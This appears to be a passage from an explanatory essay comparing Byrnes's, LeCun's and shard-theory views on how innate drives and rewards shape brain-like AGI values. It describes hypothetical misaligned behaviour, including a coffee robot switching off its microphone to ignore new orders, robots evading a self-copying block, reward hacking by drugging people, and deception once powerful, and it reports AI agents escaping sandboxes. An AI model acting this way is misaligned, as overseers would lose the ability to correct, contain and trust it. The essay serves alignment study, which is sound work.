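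In inner misalignment, the learned scores don't match the Judge's rule. For example, a robot that had learned to value lubricant might go on collecting it long after the colony had enough. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. If the neocortex really had no goals, it couldn't want to thwart anything. According to Byrnes, even this ambition grew out of rewards from the Steering Subsystem, which it now opposes. Hawkins considers that a good thing, but a designer might not want a machine to oppose its built-in drives in the same way.

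Hawkins also objected by asking why anyone would design a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones. Byrnes answered with a version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot. Suppose the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its neocortex predicts that hearing the new order will change its goal to fetching tea, so the coffee will never arrive. The Judge still scores plans by whether they lead to coffee, so it gives this future a low score and gives a high score to a plan to switch off the microphone. The robot ignores the new order because it would interfere with its current goal, even though nobody programmed it to ignore requests. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence.

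The obvious remedy is a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for this, but he says nobody knows how to install such a goal reliably. He says the same about the safety features that Hawkins compares to automatic brakes in cars. A module that blocks every attempt by the robot to copy its own code might work well while the robot is still learning. But unlike a car with automatic brakes, a cleverer robot that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the module.

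### Leaving the rewards out

Another of Byrnes's readers asked why the robot needed a Judge at all. A neocortex that only learned to predict might be an ideal tool, intelligent but without motives. A couple of years earlier, Byrnes had been "enamored" of this idea for a month or two. He gave it up partly because it seemed less safe than he had hoped, and partly because people will want robots that do things. He also came to doubt that such a system could be very capable.

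A system that learns only by prediction keeps the ideas that come true and discards the rest. But "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" each come true if the system acts on them, so it needs something besides accuracy, such as reward, to choose between them. Byrnes thinks the same applies to decisions about what to think. To solve a hard problem, people have to break it into parts, brainstorm and abandon dead ends, and they learn these habits because they are rewarded for them. He granted that a system like the language model GPT-3 could answer easier questions without doing any of this.

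Developers have since added rewards to language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes the process. People rate a model's answers, or a computer checks its programs and proofs, and training then favours the kinds of output that scored well. This fits Byrnes's view that reward helps with difficult thinking, though it doesn't prove that prediction alone could never produce such thinking.

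### LeCun's fixed costs

The most detailed plan for a machine of this kind is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes an agent that acts to keep its own "discomfort" as low as possible. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts the states these actions would lead to, and a cost module adds up the discomfort across those states. The actor revises its plan until the total is as low as it can get, carries out the first step or two, and starts again.

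The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) plays the role of innate drives. Engineers write it, and learning can't change it. The trainable critic (TC) predicts how much intrinsic cost a state will eventually lead to. To train it, the system recalls a past state, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its prediction. The intrinsic cost does roughly the same job as the rule in Byrnes's Judge, and the critic does the job of the learned scores.

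LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost might include pain when something strikes it too hard, hunger when its battery runs low, and curiosity. It might also include social drives that make the robot enjoy human company and praise and find people's pain unpleasant. He expects such machines to have the equivalent of emotions, but which ones would depend on their engineers. He compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala. Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so the two disagree about where in the brain an engineer should look for innate drives.

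Most of the learning in LeCun's design is learning to predict the world, and he says reward plays only a minor role. The few drives in the intrinsic cost would still determine what the agent used its knowledge for. He says these drives must never change, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift towards something bad. But the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of the drives, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the task. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. Unless something limits it, it could reduce the weight on empathy almost to zero without changing the empathy drive itself.

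His case for the safety of such machines has become more explicit since then. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) listed among his aims systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He said the same in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, adding that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them. He objects to fine-tuning in general because, as he told Manyika, developers can prepare a model for common questions but will always miss some unusual ones. A planner with built-in objectives would check every plan against them, including plans for situations nobody had foreseen. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he calls these constraints "guardrails" and considers such systems safe by construction. An early version of the idea appears in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*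 (2022), which counts breaking a hard-coded rule as a form of discomfort.

This is an advantage over rules that apply only to familiar cases. But the agent can avoid only the harms that its cost module detects.

### What Byrnes found missing

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts most of the architecture but objects that LeCun says too little about the intrinsic cost. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would work against human control. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. One that dislikes pain has a reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious one has a reason to get away from people who give it nothing interesting to do.

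Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but probably not curiosity, because the agent may be unable to learn without it. LeCun gives curiosity a large role. He told Manyika that a future AI should try actions whose results it can't predict, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair to watch them fall. According to Byrnes, treating the machine kindly wouldn't be enough, since sociopaths have hunger, pain and curiosity but don't reliably return kindness.

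LeCun's paper covers the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. He supposes that engineers record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. The engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. They then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

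A robot with this drive could score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them constant heroin, because they would be near the robot, free of pain and full of praise. It might also discover that films of happy people raise its score, and then that certain odd visual textures raise it even more. As with Hibbard's happiness detector, the robot can satisfy the network without making anyone happy. The critic has the same weakness, since it learns from the robot's past but must judge plans unlike anything the robot has done. An inventive planner will tend to find plans that the critic wrongly rates very highly.

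One commenter replied that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive the world model's representation of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might lessen the first problem, but said it would make the ratings harder to produce, because people would have to interpret the machine's internal concepts. Those concepts would also keep changing as the machine learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and monitoring tools could keep up. A separate response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture that might solve these problems.

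Byrnes was filling in details that LeCun had left out, so his examples count against only one plausible version of the social drives. He agrees that a solution probably exists, because human brains have drives like these and people are sometimes kind. But he isn't sure this will help engineers, because becoming kind might require growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

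### LeCun in 2026

LeCun remains confident that people will stay in charge. He told Manyika that machines will one day match people in every domain, and that "we will still be their boss". He compares this to a professor supervising a PhD student who may be smarter than the professor. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that world models are crucial for AI that acts safely. A good world model would help a machine avoid accidents, but it would also help the coffee robot predict when to switch off its microphone.

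In October LeCun dismissed a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions, including the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. If so, better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But the break-in also fits Byrnes's earlier warning to Hawkins about agents that get through a barrier while pursuing an assigned task. The agents didn't use LeCun's architecture, so the incident is weak evidence about guardrails inside a planner's own objectives.

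Later that month, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). Park (2026), reporting from the same event for the Korean site iNews24, writes that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more favorable view of fine-tuning than he expressed in earlier talks.

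In Seoul, he ruled out a takeover mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually and in many separate areas, so that no machine would suddenly acquire superhuman powers. Gradual progress would give engineers time to try out different intrinsic costs on weaker machines and correct the ones that failed. But a badly chosen drive, like the bank-balance drive in Byrnes's example, may pass every test until the machine is clever enough to exploit it.

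## Learning values from rewards: shard theory, Pope, Cannell and Byrnes

Byrnes and LeCun both expect engineers to write a brain-like machine's drives, and Byrnes thinks a mistake in them could be disastrous. In 2022 several researchers offered a more hopeful account of how drives turn into values. Evolution gave people crude drives, yet most people grow up to care about far more than food and comfort. Perhaps engineers could also start with crude drives and let the machine learn most of its values.

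### How a reward becomes a motive

The best-known account of this kind is shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out in the online essay series *Shard Theory*. Like Byrnes, they assume that the cortex learns from scratch and that fixed circuits elsewhere in the brain supply simple rewards.

Turner and Pope's standard example is a baby who comes to like juice. The baby happens to taste some juice, and the sugar activates a reward circuit. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before, such as reaching for the juice when it was in view. After a few repetitions, seeing juice makes the baby want to reach for it. They call this learned influence a "shard", and it affects the baby's decisions in some situations but not in others. At first the shard is little more than a reflex, but as the child learns more about the world, it starts to favour longer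 plans, such as walking to the kitchen or asking a parent.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates how other rewards build other shards with the example of someone whose reward circuits respond to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and gradually produces a motive to seek out friends. According to the theory, an adult's values consist of many such shards, which compete and compromise over what to do.

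Turner concludes from this that a learner shaped by reward need not want reward itself. The child wants juice, not the firing of a circuit in its brain. Someone who has never taken heroin has not learned to crave it, and can refuse it because he foresees that it would change what he wants. Similarly, a brain-like AGI might develop decent motives before it is clever enough to find loopholes in its reward function, and then avoid those loopholes to protect its motives.

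Byrnes allows for this possibility in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A learner can avoid an experience because it doesn't want to be changed, and can lock in its current motives by doing something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function. Otherwise, he expects the reward function to keep reshaping the machine's motives for as long as the machine runs. In *Two paths forward*, another chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, he compares this to children who behave as their parents taught them until they move to a distant city, where they often find that other habits suit them better. So early good motives would last only if the machine recognised each loophole before trying it, which shard theorists find more plausible than Byrnes does.

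### What the genes have to supply

Turner also argued that the genome can't specify most human values directly because, as Byrnes also says, it can't encode where in the cortex learning will store a concept such as death or a loyal friend. It can specify a reward for sugar on the tongue, but a fear of dying or a love of justice has to develop from simpler rewards and experience.

But Byrnes thinks evolution found ways around this, and that the resulting reward function is complex. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he estimates that a full description would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Its detectors can be as crude as the one mice use to detect birds. Some evidence suggests that people have an inborn face detector that actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

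The friendship example shows the gap that worries him, because it starts with a reward circuit that already responds to a friend's smile. A machine would have no such circuit unless somebody wrote one. If its only reward were for sugar, the same learning process would give it motives about sugar. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes lists shard theory among the existing explanations of why people aren't ruthless, which he calls "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". Shard theory explains fairly well how a reward could become a motive, but not why people have rewards that lead to kindness.

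### Evolution or childhood?

Pessimists often argue by analogy with evolution. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up with other goals and invented contraception, so training an AI towards one goal might well give it another. In a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objected that this compares AI training with the wrong process. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genomes that set up a learning process with certain rewards. Each person's values then formed through experience. On this view, someone loves ice cream because she has eaten it and her reward circuits responded, not because her ancient brain is misfiring in a modern world.

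Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for AI training, because training changes the network itself, much as experience changes a brain. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), its host introduced shard theory as a perspective focused on these parallels. The comparison makes the outcome of training look less alarming, because people usually come to value the kinds of things that rewarded them.

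Byrnes also thinks the evolution analogy is misleading. Evolution produced drives that then shaped people's desires, whereas AGI programmers will write the drives themselves. But he argues that they don't know what to write. Every child starts with a human reward function, so most children turning out reasonably humane is weak evidence about a machine that starts with a different one. Learning within a lifetime can also go far beyond its starting point, because people think of new ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them. A brain-like AGI that did this would keep discovering options that nobody had considered when choosing its rewards.

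If inborn drives matter as much as Byrnes thinks, children with similar learning abilities but different drives should grow up with different values. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding et al., 2005) provides a partial test. Teachers in England and Wales rated 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins on callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings. The researchers then looked at 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored far above average. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genes matter, the identical twin of a callous child should score closer to that child than a fraternal twin would. By this method, genes explained about two-thirds of the difference between the callous group and the average child, and growing up in the same family explained almost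 none. Among highly antisocial children, the genetic share of the antisocial behaviour was 81% in those with callous traits and 30% in those without.

This is better evidence about brain-like designs than most, because it concerns real brains. It suggests that a normal upbringing doesn't produce the same concern for others in every child. But the study didn't measure drives, and the genes might affect attention or fear instead. It also compared children in fairly ordinary homes, so it can't show how much effect an extreme upbringing would have. Byrnes himself mentions feral children and Romanian orphanages as evidence that upbringing matters. Even the most callous child in the sample had many human drives that a machine might lack.

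### Growing altruists in a simulation

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about neuroscience and AI, expects AGI to resemble people more closely than Byrnes does. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that deep learning is reverse-engineering the brain and that AGI will grow up immersed in human culture (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment"). Like Goertzel in his Value Learning Thesis, Cannell regards learning what people value as the easy part, since an agent that lives among others must model their goals to predict what they will do. But he doesn't expect an agent to care about people's values just because it knows them.

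Cannell's agents start out selfish. They seek empowerment, roughly the ability to control their future and keep many options open, because he thinks no agent could become intelligent without some such motive. As the agents mature, their designers have to connect what they have learned about other agents' goals to their own goals. If the designers do this too early, the agents may not learn enough about the world or each other, and if they do it too late, the agents may already be powerful and selfish.

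The difficulty is finding the right circuits among billions of learned connections. Cannell thinks evolution solved this with what he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching". A baby's crude face detector tends to fire at the same time as the better one developing in its cortex, and this correlation helps the older parts of the brain locate the new circuit and connect to it. Cannell suggests that, as a shortcut, engineers could train some early agents in a simple world, use debugging tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' goals, and build copies of those circuits into later agents as the crude detectors.

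Cannell would test the designs in simulated worlds called simboxes. The agents would live in societies with magic in place of technology, and wouldn't know about computers or suspect that anyone was watching. Human judges would score how they treated one another, and the developers would keep improving the most promising designs. In the final test, an agent that had won supreme power would choose between ruling forever and sacrificing its life to resurrect and empower everyone else. He worries that the agents might invent religions with a last judgment, because an agent that expected a reward in heaven might behave well for selfish reasons.

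The blogger Peter McCluskey liked the testing idea, but in *Blog post review* (2022) he doubted that developers could run enough simulation. A small simulated village might reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but developers would need a larger society to see how agents treat outsiders. McCluskey accepted that people mostly learn altruism, but evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the genetic influences that make this learning work, and nobody knows how hard they would be to reproduce. He also expected an agent to resist if its developers waited too long to change its goals. One reader thought the plan was circular, because a useful test would need a society of humanlike minds and nobody has those yet.

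Byrnes favours proxy matching but disputes Cannell's account of human motives. He thinks the wish for status is innate, whereas Cannell thinks infants learn it when they discover how much their parents' moods affect what happens to them. Even if Cannell is right, an agent that wanted approval only as a means of control would be a manipulator, so his account would still need a separate mechanism for altruism. Byrnes also doubts that sandbox tests would be enough, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, in a world its designers don't control.

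### Callous by default

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI with the wrong reward function to be callously indifferent to people, including its own programmers. In his example, readers see a man called Ahmed in a queue and learn that he wants ice cream and that people who wait there get some. This gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed, such as pity if he looked sad, which Byrnes attributes to their social instincts. A mind without those instincts could understand Ahmed perfectly and still treat him like any other mechanism.

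Language models seem to be a counterexample, because they have no human hypothalamus and usually behave well. Byrnes accepts that their niceness is mostly sincere, at least in models built before companies began training them heavily to succeed at tasks. He attributes it to imitation. When a model learns which word comes next in a text, it also learns to write that word in similar places, so it picks up people's kind habits along with their skills. A human brain can't turn observations into behaviour so directly. People imitate when they want to, and seeing someone they despise skateboard, for example, makes them less likely to take it up.

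A brain-like AGI, as Byrnes defines it, would get its behaviour from rewards, so watching kind people would teach it how kindness works without making it kind. He thinks heavier reward training could also erode the good behaviour of language models, because it favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. His argument is weaker for a hybrid, in which engineers start with a network trained to imitate people and then add brain-like learning. The outcome might then depend on how much of the imitated character survived.

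Experiments on language models suggest that character training can carry over to new situations, but not reliably. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training them on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

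Kutasov and colleagues' result is encouraging for systems that already have humanlike habits to build on. It is much weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, which might learn to give excellent ethical advice only because the advice earned it a reward. Lindsey's warning is also indirect evidence, but it should worry anyone who hopes that a good education will be enough for a machine that starts with less human material.

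### Two paths, and two social rewards

Byrnes sees two broad ways to avoid a callous AGI. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers choose what the machine should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to give it that goal. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, designers work out which innate drives lead people to be kind and install an edited version in the machine. The designers wouldn't know exactly what the machine would want, but they would have reason to trust the process. Byrnes recommends working on both paths, but is more hopeful about social instincts because humans show that such drives can produce altruism.

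Upbringing comes second on this path, after instincts. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and that the animals have often seriously injured someone. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AGI that already had the right instincts. Jilk and colleagues proposed roughly this approach in 2017.

Byrnes has two main hypotheses about what those instincts are. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, so you want your friends to like and admire you. He thinks it also operates when you only imagine their reaction, and that this is how people come to take pride in being honest when nobody is watching. It can also support long-term plans, because someone saving for a car feels proud of saving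 long before the car arrives.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which Byrnes published in 2026, considers how to build these rewards into a machine. Sympathy alone might lead a superintelligence to drug everyone into bliss, like the robot in Byrnes's critique of LeCun. Approval should counteract this by making the machine want to respect people's wishes and to see itself as decent. Byrnes would leave out the pleasure people take in their enemies' suffering, though he worries that removing a major emotion might interfere with empathy.

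The rewards have to respond to what the AGI thinks, not only to what it does. Byrnes expects that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want to be seen following them. To reward sympathy, the reward system must detect when the AGI is thinking that someone is happy, but this thought is one unlabelled pattern among a vast number. Byrnes tentatively favours letting the AGI watch many videos of people until it forms concepts of their emotions, and then having programmers find and label those concepts. Simple detectors for faces and voices would help show when it was thinking about a person. Rewards based on approval would also require the AGI to talk with real people who judged its actions. Byrnes admits that a full model of human emotions would help a great deal and that nobody has one.

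The notes describe several ways this could fail. The AGI might care about too few beings and ignore people, or about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might depend on a small fear of getting caught, which would vanish once it was powerful enough to deceive people safely. After arguing both sides, Byrnes concludes that some pride in honesty could survive such power, but only with the right setup. He is also unsure how to balance the two rewards, since the AGI would pursue bliss at any cost if sympathy were too strong, and sympathy would have no effect if it were too weak.

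If programmers keep using the labels to update the AGI's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AGI's concepts will keep changing until its old reactions attach to the wrong things. Byrnes leans towards continuing the updates, mainly because people's values already work this way.

Byrnes's favourite plan is an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would hate being confused and love understanding things, and he hopes that adding approval reward would also make it take pride in telling people the truth. It would then advise humanity on how to survive more dangerous AIs. Byrnes bases this partly on his own personality and admits that the mechanism looks convoluted. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse. He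 next wants to study why adults differ so much in personality, because he thinks much of the variation comes from innate drives of different strengths, and AGI designers would need to know which strengths make a person honest.
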